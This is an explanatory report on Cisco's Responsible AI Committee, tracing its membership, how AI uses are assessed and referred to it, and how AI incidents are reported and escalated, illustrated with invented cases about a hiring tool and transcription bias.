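# Cisco's Responsible AI Committee: membership, review process and incident handling

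## How the committee began and who sits on it

The Responsible AI Committee is a group of senior executives at Cisco Systems, the American networking and security company, who oversee how the company builds, sells and uses artificial intelligence. It advises Cisco's leaders and staff, reviews proposed uses of AI that the company regards as sensitive or high-risk, and examines reports of bias or discrimination. There is little public information about the committee, almost all of it from Cisco, and the fullest account of its membership is one sentence long.

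Cisco designs, makes and sells networking, telecommunications and cybersecurity technology (Cisco, 2025). In fiscal 2021 it had 79,500 employees in 95 countries and about $50 billion in revenue, according to its 2021 Purpose Report, *Our Purpose, Our Progress*. By late 2023 the company had been putting predictive AI into its products for over a decade, its chief legal officer wrote in *Responsible AI is built on a foundation of privacy*. Its uses include spotting network anomalies, predicting security threats and assisting with technical support. Cisco's Webex meeting software can recognise the faces of enrolled participants, and its Meraki security cameras detect people and vehicles without identifying anyone, according to Cisco's 2022 submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Some features run on a model provided by Microsoft, according to *AI Development, Data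 Privacy, Security, and Safety*, a Webex help page. Cisco also buys AI tools for its own operations and sells infrastructure on which other companies run their AI.

The committee oversees the rules in Cisco's Responsible AI Framework, a two-page public document. The 2024 version covers AI that Cisco develops for customers, outside models that it builds on, and AI tools for its internal operations. The list does not include network equipment that customers buy to run their own AI.

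### Privacy reviews and human rights commitments, 2015 to 2020

Cisco already reviewed its products for security and privacy before it had an AI committee. Its Secure Development Lifecycle requires a sequence of security and privacy checks during product development. Cisco (2018) described the lifecycle as a repeatable and measurable process that reduces the number and severity of software vulnerabilities. In 2015 the company created a dedicated privacy team, which carries out privacy impact assessments as part of the lifecycle. These assessments examine how a product or internal application handles personal data, and Cisco will not approve a product for launch, or an application for its own IT systems, without one.

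Cisco built its AI programme on its privacy programme and modelled its AI assessment on its privacy assessment, according to the chief legal officer's 2023 post. Cisco's *Our Data Privacy Journey* (2023) likewise puts the first chief privacy officer, the move of privacy assessments into the lifecycle and the AI principles on a single timeline.

The other tradition was human rights. After adopting its first Global Human Rights Policy, Cisco formed a Human Rights Working Group with experts from eleven functions. Cisco listed these functions in its account of fiscal 2019, and engineering, legal, security, sales and government affairs also appear in later descriptions of the AI committee. Cisco's history of the framework does not connect the two bodies, and the overlap suggests only that the company was already familiar with panels drawn from many departments.

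In 2018 Cisco published position statements on six topics, including AI. It promised a "human rights by design" approach, under which it would assess the human rights risks of new products and review the long-term effects of existing ones. The AI statement listed the rights at stake (non-discrimination, privacy, free expression, children's rights and labour rights) and named court sentencing, credit and the shortlisting of job candidates as areas where AI could discriminate. Cisco made modest practical commitments to raise its engineers' awareness of higher-risk uses, support academic programmes in ethics and human rights, and encourage dialogue between professions. It did not announce a committee to review AI.

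In 2019 Cisco began organised work on AI under the name AI/ML Trust Strategy (ML stands for machine learning). It said in its account of fiscal 2020 that its engineering, security, privacy, human rights, customer trust and other teams were working together to write internal policies and standards. It had appointed an executive sponsor, whom it did not name. For fiscal 2021, it planned to review its Secure Development Lifecycle, adapt it for AI, and then test the new requirements in pilots.

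That plan is hard to reconcile with the later claim in Cisco's *Human Rights Due Diligence* that the company incorporated security, privacy and human rights principles into AI design "in 2018", using the existing lifecycle. An older version of the text doesn't include that sentence. If the lifecycle still needed adapting for AI in fiscal 2021, the 2018 date probably refers to the published commitment, not to working controls. The fiscal 2020 account is better evidence because Cisco wrote it while the work was under way.

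### The expert group and the committee of 2021

By the time of its fiscal 2021 Purpose Report, Cisco had replaced the Trust Strategy with a "Responsible AI/ML Framework", and the report described two bodies within it. The first was an expert group that included engineers, lawyers, government affairs staff, and specialists in human rights, security and privacy. It worked with outside experts to bring human rights principles into the design and use of AI. Cisco had also developed mandatory design requirements for every product with AI, working with the engineers who would have to meet them.

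Above this sat the Responsible AI/ML Committee. Cisco wrote that the committee "will" do four things:

- set Cisco's responsible AI policies and practices and drive their adoption;
- review sensitive, high-risk and "edge" uses whose risks Cisco could not effectively mitigate;
- review incident reports of bias or discrimination;
- advise Cisco's leadership and employees on responsible AI issues, technologies, processes and best practices.

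Cisco described the expert group and the design requirements as things it already had, but used the future tense for the committee, which leaves its founding date uncertain. The committee may have existed on paper without having met, or Cisco may have been stating its remit. Cisco's White House submission of 13 January 2022 is firmer evidence, since it says that Cisco "has established" the committee. Cisco has given no founding date, so the documents support only the conclusion that the committee existed by that date.

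The committee's listed duties had also changed slightly by then. In the submission, it reviews proposed uses and incident reports, gives advice and oversees adoption of the framework. Setting policy is no longer listed, and it does not reappear in the framework documents of 2022 and 2024. The committee may have lost that power, which would reduce its influence, but the omission could equally be an editor's attempt to shorten the text. Cisco has never commented on the difference in these documents. The test for which uses reach the committee, which is part of the assessment procedure, also changed.

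### The public framework of 2022

Cisco publicly launched the framework in 2022, and its account of the launch begins with a fault in Webex's virtual backgrounds, which hide the room behind a speaker. Early research versions performed badly with certain hair textures and styles and in some lighting, and they sometimes cut off part of the person. The engineers traced the problem to training images that did not represent the people who used Webex. They gathered broader data, some of it contributed by users, and corrected the feature before release. In its 2022 Purpose Report, Cisco wrote that it "built on the learnings from the Webex team" when it launched the framework.

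This history is incomplete. The framework was already in the fiscal 2021 report, with design requirements and an incident team, and the Trust Strategy goes back to 2019. The Webex case is better understood as one source of the framework. It is also a useful example of the kind of fault the framework is meant to address, one that affects some groups of users more than others and that engineers can fix if they look for it before launch.

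The framework is based on six Responsible AI Principles. As Cisco set them out in 2022, transparency means telling users when AI is in use, what it is for and what controls apply to it. Fairness means finding and correcting harmful bias, in particular where AI is directly involved in a "consequential decision", which Cisco defines as one that could have a legal or human rights impact on individuals or groups. Accountability requires teams to document their uses of AI and assess their impact. Privacy requires that any use of personal data be permitted, proportional and fair. Security means resisting attacks, including those aimed at machine learning itself. Reliability means producing consistent results under varying conditions.

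Under accountability, Cisco also lists oversight by "a group of cross-functional leaders", a phrase it kept when it revised the principles (Cisco, 2024). This group is presumably the committee, although neither version uses the committee's name.

The framework turns the principles into five areas of work. Guidance and oversight is the committee's role. Controls are the checks Cisco applies during design, through the Secure Development Lifecycle. Incident management deals with reported problems. Industry leadership covers work with other companies and in industry forums, and external engagement covers governments, legislation and research institutions. In the post announcing the initiative, Cisco wrote that it had put development guidelines, testing and response protocols into the lifecycle, so the adaptation planned for fiscal 2021 had happened in at least some form by then.

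### The membership lists

Cisco has listed the committee's members only by function, without naming them. The earliest list is in the White House submission. Cisco revised it for the 2022 framework, a copy of which is on the reseller CDW's website, and again in 2024.

| Submission of January 2022, Cisco | Framework of 2022, Cisco | Framework of 2024, Cisco |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of business | Business units | Engineering |
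| Sales | Sales | Sales |
| Privacy | Privacy | Privacy |
| Security | Security | Security |
| Human rights | Human rights | Human rights |
| Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Government affairs | Government affairs | Government affairs |
| (absent) | Human resources | Human resources |
| Other functions | Other functions | Other functions |

The list of departments changed twice, adding human resources during 2022 and replacing business units with engineering in 2024. Every version ends with "other functions", so a department that isn't listed may still have been represented on the committee.

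The addition of engineering to the committee in the 2024 framework may have changed a lot or very little. In both versions of the framework, the business units propose the sensitive or high-risk uses that the committee reviews. On a literal reading, the 2022 committee included executives from the units whose proposals it reviewed, and the 2024 committee replaced them with technical leaders. But engineering leaders may work inside those same business units, in which case only the label changed. Engineering may also have been represented earlier. In a blog post of 18 August 2022, Cisco (2022) described a committee of senior executives "across Cisco businesses, engineering, and operations". That wording is too loose to serve as a membership list, since it omits privacy, legal and human rights, but it places engineering on the committee two years before the framework did.

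Cisco does not explain why it chose these functions. What follows is inference from the work that each of them does elsewhere in the company:

- Engineering can tell the committee whether a safeguard is feasible and what it would cost in time or performance. Business unit executives would know more about why the product needs the feature at all.
- Sales knows what customers are asking for, which is sometimes the very thing in dispute. Many Meraki customers have asked Cisco to make its cameras identify people, and Cisco has refused because it sees a high probability of misuse, giving up potential revenue. Cisco does not attribute that decision to the committee, but it is the kind of choice on which sales and human rights staff could be expected to differ.
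- Privacy and security bring the review methods from which the AI controls grew, and with them long experience of holding up a launch.
- Human rights specialists can consider people who are affected by a product without being Cisco's customers, such as a passer-by on camera.
- Legal and government affairs can judge a proposal against present law and against legislation that is still on its way.
- Human resources has an obvious interest in AI that Cisco uses on its own staff and applicants. The 2018 statement had already given the shortlisting of job candidates as an example of possible discrimination.

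Every list also specifies senior executives, who can commit their departments to a decision but are unlikely to have time to examine each AI feature themselves.

The excerpt from Cisco's 2022 Purpose Report refers to a Responsible AI Working Group that puts new technologies through impact assessments, offers guidance on managing risks to human rights, and provides accountability through incident reporting. The Working Group handles these operating tasks, while the committee reviews difficult cases and has overall oversight. The Working Group may be the expert group of 2021 under a new name, since both work on applying the principles to products, but Cisco does not confirm this. Cisco also does not describe the group's membership or say whether the group reports to the committee.

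### Names, chair and meetings

Cisco's public documents on the committee do not name a chair or any members. They also do not give the number of seats, term of office, quorum or meeting schedule. The fiscal 2021 Purpose Report describes the AI committee's duties without identifying a chair, though it lists the chief legal officer as chair of the Human Rights Advisory Committee and the senior vice president of supply chain operations as chair of a committee on human rights in the supply chain.

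Bylines do not establish who sits on the committee, because executives often write about programmes they do not sit on. Anurag Dhingra, a senior vice president, wrote the post announcing the initiative and the one of August 2022. Dev Stahlkopf, the chief legal officer, described Cisco's AI governance in a post on the EU AI Pact, a set of voluntary commitments that companies made ahead of the EU's AI law. Both are senior executives from functions on the list, but none of these posts identifies its author as a member.

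*Building Accountable AI Programs* (2024), a study by the data policy think tank Centre for Information Policy Leadership, draws on interviews with 20 organisations, including Cisco. One case study describes an unnamed "digital communications technology organization" whose leaders chose the engineering representative to head its Responsible AI Governance Committee because they saw engineering as the first line of defence. The description fits Cisco, which moved engineering to the front of its own list in the same year. But it could also fit Vodafone, Telefonica or another participant, and Cisco's committee has a different name, so the case study is not evidence that an engineer chairs it.

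In September 2026, Cisco's *Responsible AI* web page referred to "Advisors from our Responsible AI Committee of senior executives across Cisco" but did not list the functions represented. It is unclear whether these advisors are the executives themselves or people who work for them. The 2024 framework remains the latest source with a detailed list, and Cisco has not stated whether the same functions are still represented.

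## How AI uses are assessed and when they reach the committee

Trained assessors do the routine reviews of Cisco's AI uses through the AI impact assessment, and the committee's executives review only those that Cisco regards as sensitive or high-risk. Cisco has described the assessment in some detail but has said much less about how a use gets from the assessors to the committee, or what the committee can do about it.

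### From privacy assessment to AI assessment

Cisco requires a privacy impact assessment before any product launch or internal deployment. This is the older of the two assessments and, on paper, still the stricter. After reviewing a product, Cisco publishes a Privacy Data Sheet for customers that describes how the product handles personal data. In fiscal 2025 the privacy organisation also began sending product developers questionnaires about how they collect, use and store data, according to Cisco's *FY25 Purpose Report*. That year the organisation also extended its remit to some non-personal data, such as the data that smart devices generate.

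The launch rule requires the review to take place before launch. Cisco does not say what happens when reviewers find a problem that the product team cannot fix, though presumably the launch is delayed.

A privacy review can miss many of the problems that arise with AI. It could miss a failure like that of the Webex virtual backgrounds, which did not work on certain hairstyles, because a team can get full consent for every training image and still have images that do not represent its users. Cisco therefore built a separate AI assessment modeled on its privacy review.

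In its post on the EU AI Pact, Cisco dates this process to 2023, when generative AI was spreading. Some kind of assessment existed before that, since the 2022 principles mention a "responsible AI assessment". Cisco's *FY24 Purpose Report* (2024) also describes two years of work to "evolve and mature" the process, so Cisco probably rebuilt it in 2023 rather than creating it then. The name was not yet fixed, as Cisco called it the RAI assessment in its November 2023 post and the AI impact assessment in a nearly identical article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

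Cisco carries out the assessment in two situations: when its engineers are developing a product or feature that uses AI, and when it engages an outside vendor to provide AI tools or services for its own operations. For each submission, the assessors gather information about:

- the underlying model, and any outside technology or vendors involved;
- the training data, and any fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a particular task);
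- the prompts, which are the instructions given to the model;
- privacy practices;
- the methods used for testing.

Assessors look at unintended uses as well as intended ones. In a hypothetical case, a manager could use a tool that summarises meetings to track who speaks up and who complains. An assessor should ask about that use even if the product team never planned for it.

For Webex features, the assessors also examine how the model behaves and whether its outputs are fair, according to Cisco's *AI Transparency Technical Notes*, a set of answers for customers. Checking outputs matters most when Cisco builds on another company's model and cannot inspect the training data. One such feature summarises contact centre conversations using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, supplied by Microsoft. Cisco's *Text Summarization AI Transparency Technical Note* (2024) refers customers to OpenAI's documentation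 for the data sources and to Microsoft's for fairness. The assessors may have had more information than customers did, but for a bought-in model they probably depend heavily on what the supplier discloses.

Cisco completed more than 275 AI impact assessments in fiscal 2024, or about five a week. That is far more than a committee of senior executives could examine closely, so it matters which ones reach it. Cisco has not disclosed how many assessors it has, how it trains them, how long an assessment takes or whether it produces a risk score.

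### Which uses Cisco assesses

The stated scope of assessment has widened. In 2021 Cisco required every product with AI to follow its design requirements, but its description of those requirements in that year's Purpose Report did not mention assessing each use.

Under the 2022 framework, Cisco would assess a model and its data only if they played a direct part in decisions with a possible "adverse legal or human rights impact". This is close to Cisco's definition of a consequential decision, with the word "adverse" added. A model that scores loan applicants clearly falls within this scope, but one that spots unusual network traffic normally does not. Cisco introduced the framework with the example of virtual backgrounds that cut off part of someone's hair on screen, but this fault seems unlikely to qualify either, since it does not involve a decision about that person.

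However, Cisco wrote in its principles of the same year that "we scrutinize each of our AI offerings". The two statements are compatible if Cisco gave every product a basic check under the design requirements and gave only consequential decisions a full assessment. Cisco has not confirmed that it did this.

By November 2023, the restriction to consequential decisions no longer applied. Both situations Cisco described then depend on whether a product or tool uses AI, regardless of what it decides. This is a large change because it brings in features that look harmless until someone examines them.

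The 2024 framework is more guarded. In it Cisco requires assessments for "relevant AI use cases, models, and functions", and commits to meeting or exceeding the assessment standards of the markets where it operates. It does not define "relevant". Elsewhere Cisco has dropped the qualifier altogether:

- The 2024 note on text summarisation states that each AI feature undergoes an assessment, and the feature it describes was an optional beta.
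- On its Webex help page, Cisco extends the claim beyond Webex to "every AI powered feature at Cisco".
- In the fiscal 2025 Purpose Report, Cisco writes that it performs an assessment before it "provides, integrates, or deploys AI".

The last of these is the broadest, since it covers internal tools as well as products. It is also the clearest about timing, placing the assessment before deployment.

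The word "relevant" in the governance framework may be a deliberate exemption for minor uses, since companies usually draft such frameworks more carefully than annual reports. It may also just be loose wording that no longer matches Cisco's practice. The claim of universal coverage is best supported for product features, where Cisco has repeated it to customers in several documents. For internal tools, the support comes from general statements, and outsiders cannot check the claim against a list of the AI tools that Cisco uses.

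Cisco is also vague about reassessment. When it launched the framework, Cisco promised a "continuous assessment and management loop" with designers, developers and partners, and its principles require teams to consider impacts until the end of a system's life. Neither document specifies how often to reassess a system or which changes would require a new assessment. This matters for products such as the summarisation feature, because Cisco wrote in 2024 that it was evaluating other models and would probably add some as options, and a new model can behave quite differently even if the product otherwise looks the same.

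### Which uses go to the committee

Between 2021 and 2022, Cisco changed its criteria for referring AI uses to the committee. In 2021 the committee was to review "sensitive, high-risk, and edge use cases that cannot be effectively mitigated". Since 2022 its task under the framework has been to review "sensitive or high-risk uses of AI proposed by our business units".

In risk management terms, this is a move from residual risk, which remains after safeguards, to inherent risk, which exists before them. Suppose engineers propose a camera feature with an obvious privacy problem, then solve it by processing the images on the camera and deleting them at once. The feature would not go to the committee under the 2021 wording, because the safeguard works, but it would under the later wording, because the use was sensitive when the business unit proposed it. On paper, the committee should now see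 more cases and see them earlier, while the product is still easy to change.

The new wording also omits "edge" cases, which are unusual uses that do not fit the normal categories. In 2021, such a case could go to the committee if nobody could find an adequate safeguard. Now it has no obvious route there unless someone classifies it as sensitive or high-risk.

These differences may not mean much, since each test is a single line in a summary document and Cisco's internal procedure could contain both. The responsible AI web page that Cisco had online in September 2026 does not include a referral test. The 2024 framework is still the latest public version.

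Cisco publishes no definition of "high-risk" or "sensitive". In its 2022 principles, it promised additional "integrity controls" where an AI system could affect safety. In the 2024 version, it extended these controls to any use that is "potentially a higher risk" and added further validation and testing. So a higher-risk use should get more testing whether or not it goes to the committee. But Cisco does not say what besides a possible effect on safety makes a use higher-risk, or whether this category is the same as the framework's "high-risk".

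For comparison, Galusha's *AI Governance Toolkit* offers a template policy for companies. It defines high-risk AI as systems that could materially affect human rights, health, safety or significant economic interests, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. The template sorts uses into four tiers. It bans some outright, requires committee approval and a full assessment for high-risk ones, sends moderate-risk ones to privacy or legal staff, and requires only registration for the rest. Cisco may have a similar internal scheme. Publishing one would let outsiders tell whether a given product should have gone to the committee.

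A reasonable argument for leaving the term open is that a fixed list goes out of date and can give a team an excuse not to refer something new. But an open term leaves the executives dependent on the judgement of whoever applies the label. If an assessor or a business unit underrates a use's risk, the committee may not hear of it until something goes wrong.

Cisco signed the EU AI Pact in September 2024, which suggests that it sorts its AI uses by risk. Signatories commit to mapping their high-risk uses of AI, among other things, and Cisco wrote that its AI impact assessment does this. The pact prepares companies for the EU's AI Act, so the map presumably draws on that law's categories, but Cisco has not published the map or its criteria.

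Cisco also claims that its framework aligns with the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute, which has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Cisco's *What is responsible AI?*, an explainer that was online in August 2026, repeats the claim. Cisco doesn't show in either the explainer or the 2023 post which parts of its process correspond to which function. The process does broadly resemble the NIST framework, since an assessment maps and measures risks and the controls manage them, but the same could be said of most corporate AI programmes.

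### Whether Cisco can stop a use at this stage

It is unclear whether a product must pass the AI assessment before launch, as it must pass the privacy assessment. The strongest evidence that it must is the fiscal 2025 report's statement that Cisco always performs the AI assessment before deployment, which means teams at least cannot skip it. Cisco also modelled the process on the privacy assessment, and the 2024 framework uses the word "require".

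The November 2023 post describes both the privacy and AI assessments, but only the privacy assessment comes with an explicit statement that Cisco will refuse approval without it. The chief legal officer, who oversees the privacy organisation, wrote the post and had every reason to mention it if approval also depended on the AI assessment. The AI assessment was new at the time, so Cisco may have made it a condition of approval since. The public documents show at most that an assessment should come before launch. They do not establish that a bad result prevents a launch.

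In practice the difference may be small for many products. An AI feature that handles personal data has to go through the privacy review anyway, and the privacy staff could hold it up. The doubt matters more for a system that protects privacy but produces unfair results.

The committee's power is just as uncertain. Cisco describes its work with the verbs "review", "advise" and "oversee", but never "approve" or "reject". By contrast, Galusha's template explicitly requires committee approval for high-risk uses. Still, Cisco planned in 2021 to refer risks that nobody could mitigate to the committee, which would be odd if it could only comment on them. Senior executives can also usually stop projects in their own departments without a formal veto. A use the committee firmly opposed would probably not go ahead, but this is an inference from the members' seniority. Cisco has not published an example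 of the committee blocking, changing or approving anything.

### An invented example: buying a hiring tool

Suppose Cisco's human resources department wants to buy software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The table shows how the purchase would move through the review process. "Documented" means Cisco has described the step in general terms, "inferred" means the step follows plausibly from what Cisco has published, and "unknown" means there is too little information to judge.

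| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The tool enters the AI impact assessment | Documented | Cisco assesses AI tools that it buys for its own operations. It does not say who makes the submission. |
| Cisco reviews the vendor's security and safety | Documented | Cisco states that all its third-party vendors undergo such reviews. |
| The privacy team reviews the handling of applicants' data | Documented | Any application in Cisco's IT environment needs this review. The rule is less clear for software that runs only on the vendor's servers. |
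| Assessors examine the model, training data and testing | Documented | These are standard parts of the assessment. How much the vendor must disclose is unknown. |
| Assessors check whether past hiring data has taught the tool to favour some groups | Inferred | Fairness is one of the principles, and biased training data is a known cause of unfair rankings. |
| Assessors treat the ranking as part of a consequential decision | Inferred | Cisco's 2018 statement named the shortlisting of candidates as an area where AI could discriminate. |
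| Cisco adds further testing and controls | Inferred | Cisco does this for higher-risk uses, and hiring very probably counts as one. |
| The tool goes to the committee | Inferred | It looks high-risk, but the framework refers to proposals from "business units", and human resources is not usually called one. |
| The committee allows, changes or rejects the purchase | Unknown | Cisco does not describe the committee's decisions or its powers. |
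| Recruiters receive permission to use the tool | Documented | Employees may use only approved AI tools. Cisco does not say who approves them. |
| Cisco reassesses the tool after the vendor updates its model | Unknown | Cisco has not published a rule for reassessment. |

*How We Lead with Trust*, Cisco's code of conduct for fiscal 2026, contains the rule about approved tools. It also limits which classifications of data employees may use with each tool, so a recruiter could be allowed to use the software but not to load confidential records into it. These rules are the clearest sign that Cisco requires approval before employees use AI tools internally. It is unclear whether that approval depends on the AI impact assessment, the privacy review or some other check.

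The example also shows a possible conflict of interest, because a human resources executive sits on the committee and would be reviewing a purchase by their own department. That executive would also know the most about how recruiters use rankings in practice, which is a good reason to include them in the review. Cisco has not said whether members step aside from decisions about their own proposals.

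### AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, strain this process more than features that only produce text. Cisco already uses agents internally. When an employee asks for two weeks off, an agent can log the request and offer to write to their manager, according to Fortune's *How Cisco uses AI agents, nudges to cut bureaucracy* (2025). Cisco's internal AI assistant also has a registry for connecting remote agents and MCP servers, which give AI models access to outside tools and data.

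Cisco has not publicly explained how its AI impact assessment treats agents. The 2026 versions of its responsible AI page and explainer do not mention a special procedure for agents. The aspects Cisco has listed for assessment were chosen in 2023 and suit a model that answers questions. They do not explicitly include which systems an agent can enter, what it can do without a person's approval, or whether someone can undo its actions. An assessor could raise all of these under unintended uses or testing, and the general extra controls for higher-risk uses would apply to agents too.

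Cisco also uses technical safeguards, scanning users' prompts and the tools on MCP servers for malicious code and hidden threats, according to its *AI in the workplace*. For its customers, Cisco (2026) announced products that limit what agents can access and make each agent accountable to a human employee. These controls address some of the right risks, but they work while an agent is running. They don't replace an impact assessment, which considers beforehand whether Cisco should give an agent a particular job.

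The registry makes it important whether Cisco assesses every agent that staff connect or only the assistant as a whole, and Cisco has not said which it does. If it assesses every agent, the number of assessments could rise far above the 275 of fiscal 2024. If it assesses only the assistant, an agent with access to payroll could be covered by an assessment done for a much simpler tool.

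## How AI incidents are reported and escalated

When someone reports a fault in a Cisco AI product, a team of Cisco staff analyses the report and brings in the engineers who can fix the problem. The Responsible AI Committee reviews reports of bias or discrimination. Cisco's documents differ on whether the committee also hears about other failures, such as an assistant that gives customers false information.

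### The process from 2021 to 2026

In 2021 the process began when a customer, partner or employee reported an unfair, biased or discriminatory decision. The Responsible AI/ML Incident Response Team analysed the report and engaged whichever team could resolve it. Cisco wrote that it "may report back" afterwards on its findings and the fix, either to the person who complained or to a broader group of customers, employees and partners. The committee was to review reports of bias, but Cisco did not say whether this would happen before or after the fix.

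Cisco later changed most of these steps:

| | Purpose Report of 2021, Cisco | Framework of 2022, Cisco | Framework of 2024, Cisco | Web page of September 2026, Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What enters the process | Unfair, biased or discriminatory decisions | AI incidents involving bias and discrimination | Reported AI incidents | AI incidents, including any bias or discrimination |
| Who analyses it | Responsible AI/ML Incident Response Team | Responsible AI Incident Response Team | AI Governance Team | Not stated |
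| Role of senior bodies | Committee reviews reports of bias or discrimination | "Governance board" receives incidents; committee reviews reports of bias or discrimination | Committee reviews reports for bias or discrimination | Committee receives AI incidents |
| Who learns the outcome | Cisco "may" tell the submitter or a broader group | The submitter or a broader group | The submitter or a broader group | Not stated |

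In 2022 Cisco brought AI incidents into its existing response system for security, data breaches and privacy. Cisco said in August of that year that it had added "a small team" to the system to review AI incidents and work with engineering on them. The framework also dropped the word "may", which committed Cisco to reporting back. The commitment is loose, since Cisco could meet it by telling a broader group about the fix without replying to the person who complained.

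Cisco's 2022 framework did not define the "governance board" that was to receive AI incidents. It was most likely the committee, which was already responsible for reviewing reports of bias, the only incidents the framework covered. Cisco's later web page supports this reading, since it names the committee as the recipient. But the 2022 framework used the committee's full name elsewhere, and Cisco had no obvious reason to switch, so the board could also have been a body that oversaw the security and privacy response system.

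In 2024 Cisco stopped limiting the intake step to bias. The change was probably smaller than it looks, because Cisco had not applied the limit consistently before. The August 2022 post refers to "AI-related incidents" in general, and in its Purpose Report that December Cisco described incident reporting of "human rights, privacy, and security concerns". The 2024 wording may describe what staff were already doing.

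The same revision removed the mention of the governance board. Cisco now commits to "track and report AI incidents" but does not say which internal body receives the reports.

The AI Governance Team may be the old response team under a new name. Cisco also uses the term "AI Governance program" for work closely tied to its impact assessments. If the same staff assess products and handle complaints, they would already know a product well when a complaint arrives, but they would also be judging faults their own assessment missed. Cisco has not said whether the two groups overlap.

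### Incidents that do not involve bias

The 2021 process would not have covered an incident unrelated to bias, such as a meeting assistant recording a decision that nobody made and a customer acting on it. Under the 2024 framework, the AI Governance Team should handle such an incident. However, the committee's task is still to review "incident reports for bias or discrimination", so on the ordinary reading it would not see this report.

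That phrase could also mean that the committee reads all incident reports and looks for signs of bias, in which case it would see the false record too. In 2022 Cisco said the committee reviewed incident reports "of" bias or discrimination, and in 2024 it changed "of" to "for". A one-word change is weak evidence for this reading, and it may just be careless editing.

Cisco's web page, as of September 2026, says that AI incidents, "including any elements involving bias or discrimination", go to the committee. Taken at face value, this covers the false record. But the text may be older than the 2024 framework. It names the three industry groups that were in the 2022 framework and that Cisco removed in 2024, and the newest post it links to dates from November 2023. The page is therefore weak evidence that Cisco has widened the committee's role since 2024.

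Both documents could be accurate if the committee receives a summary of all AI incidents but examines only those that involve bias. That would be a sensible use of senior executives' time, but Cisco has not described this arrangement. It also has not said whether a serious incident that did not involve bias, such as one that put someone in danger, would go to the committee urgently.

### Where people send their reports

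The most specific instructions are in Cisco's *Defining Artificial Intelligence Security Vulnerabilities*, a page of questions and answers last updated in March 2024. Cisco expressly links three channels to AI there:

- for security vulnerabilities, the Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT);
- for bias or discriminatory behaviour, the ethics team, by web form or email;
- for leaks of personal data and other privacy problems, a privacy web form.

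The false meeting record fits none of these. A customer would probably report it to ordinary technical support, but Cisco does not say how support staff would recognise an AI incident or where they would send it.

PSIRT has the most detailed public procedure. Cisco defines an AI vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in a model, related software or hardware code that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. A hidden instruction that makes an assistant reveal private files could qualify. Under Cisco's *Security Vulnerability Policy*, updated in September 2025, PSIRT prioritizes each problem it learns of, coordinates a fix and then notifies all customers at once. It also shares the results of its initial investigation with the person who reported the problem.

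The policy does not include a role for the committee. During an investigation, PSIRT shares sensitive information only with people who need to know it and can help with the fix, which seems to exclude most of the committee's members. So a security advisory about an AI product is evidence that PSIRT handled the flaw, but not that the committee heard about it. Cisco also does not connect the committee to the playbook for AI security incidents that it developed with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and other companies to coordinate the response between governments and industry.

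Cisco's data breach procedure is older than its Responsible AI Framework. According to Cisco's *Our Data Protection Incident Response Framework* (2020), staff log each case in a dedicated tool and rate it from low to critical. Investigators then work out the extent of the exposure, including who had access to the data and who viewed it. An Incident Commander leads the response, and the team ensures that Cisco gives any notice required by contract or regulation. According to Cisco's *Security, Privacy, and Trust*, the company's data and computer security response teams work around the clock. Neither document links these teams to AI incidents, but the Responsible AI Framework includes data breach response in Cisco's system for handling such incidents. The privacy web form presumably leads to the data team when personal data has leaked, though Cisco does not say so.

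Bias reports take a different route from both. Cisco directs them to its *Reporting Ethics Concerns* page, which lists an email address and the EthicsLine, a confidential service available online or by telephone at any hour. People making reports can remain anonymous where local law permits. Cisco calls the EthicsLine its "primary grievance mechanism" for human rights concerns, and by fiscal 2024 it accepted reports in 27 languages. Any stakeholder can use it, a wider group than the customers, partners and employees covered by the 2021 process, so a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool could file a report.

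Cisco's EthicsLine is mainly for reports of misconduct, and AI bias does not fit it well. Cisco does not mention AI on the reporting page. According to Cisco's *FAQ* for the service, reports go first to the Ethics Office and then to the people responsible for investigating them. Complaints of discrimination at work, for example, go to the Employee Relations team, which probably could not fix a biased speech model. Someone in the Ethics Office would have to recognise a report as an AI incident and pass it to the AI Governance Team. The office received 1,784 reports of all kinds in fiscal 2024, according to Cisco, so a rare type of complaint could easily be missed or sent to the wrong team.

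### An invented example: transcription and accents

Suppose a company uses automatic transcription in its Webex meetings and finds that the transcripts are much worse for its staff in Lagos than for its staff in London. The problem is realistic because the Webex engine's error rate varies with speakers' accents, as Abdelrahman, who led product management for speech AI at Cisco, acknowledged in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Machine Learning Transcription Engines*. Abdelrahman used the standard word error rate, which is the number of wrong, extra and missing words divided by the number of words spoken. If 1,000 words spoken in London produce 50 wrong, 10 extra and 20 missing words, the rate is 8%. If 1,000 words spoken in Lagos produce 150, 30 and 60, the rate is 24%.

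The company would probably have to discover this itself. Webex's *Security FAQ* says that Cisco has no formal schedule for telling customers about false outputs or declining performance in a related product, the AI agents that customers set up in their contact centres. Cisco also publishes no regular report on bias in these agents.

Under Cisco's March 2024 instructions, the company reporting the incident would use the ethics channel. If it files a report through the EthicsLine, it receives a "Report Key", a number that lets it return to add details or answer questions. Cisco staff then initially assess whether they have enough information to proceed. The first gap in the documents is that Cisco does not explain how a report then gets from the Ethics Office to the AI Governance Team.

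The AI Governance Team analyses the report and brings in the Webex engineers. They could compare error rates across accents and, if the training recordings contained few Nigerian speakers, add more recordings of them. Cisco used the same kind of remedy for its virtual backgrounds. It could fix meeting transcription without outside help because, as Abdelrahman explained, it built the engine itself. Some contact centre agents instead use speech recognition from another company, Deepgram, so Cisco would depend on its supplier for a fix there. The documents do not cover what happens to the feature in the meantime, including whether Cisco would warn other customers.

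This report concerns bias, so the committee should review it, but engineers could just as easily classify it as an ordinary accuracy problem, in which case the committee would not. In 2021 the report might not have qualified, since Cisco then referred to biased "decisions" and a transcript is not a decision. The case for treating it as bias is stronger under the 2024 principles, where Cisco recommends testing across "demographic, linguistic, and geographic groups". Cisco does not say when the committee would see the report or whether it could demand a better fix.

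### Severity levels, deadlines and appeals

Cisco publishes severity levels for security flaws but not for AI incidents. PSIRT uses an industry scoring system that runs up to 10, and Cisco generally treats scores of 9.0 and above as critical, 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 4.0 to 6.9 as medium. These scores would be little help with the Lagos transcripts because they measure damage to security. The data breach ratings are similarly limited because they measure the exposure of data. A scale for AI incidents would also have to account for factors such as how many people a fault affects and whether it influences decisions about them. Cisco may have such a scale internally.

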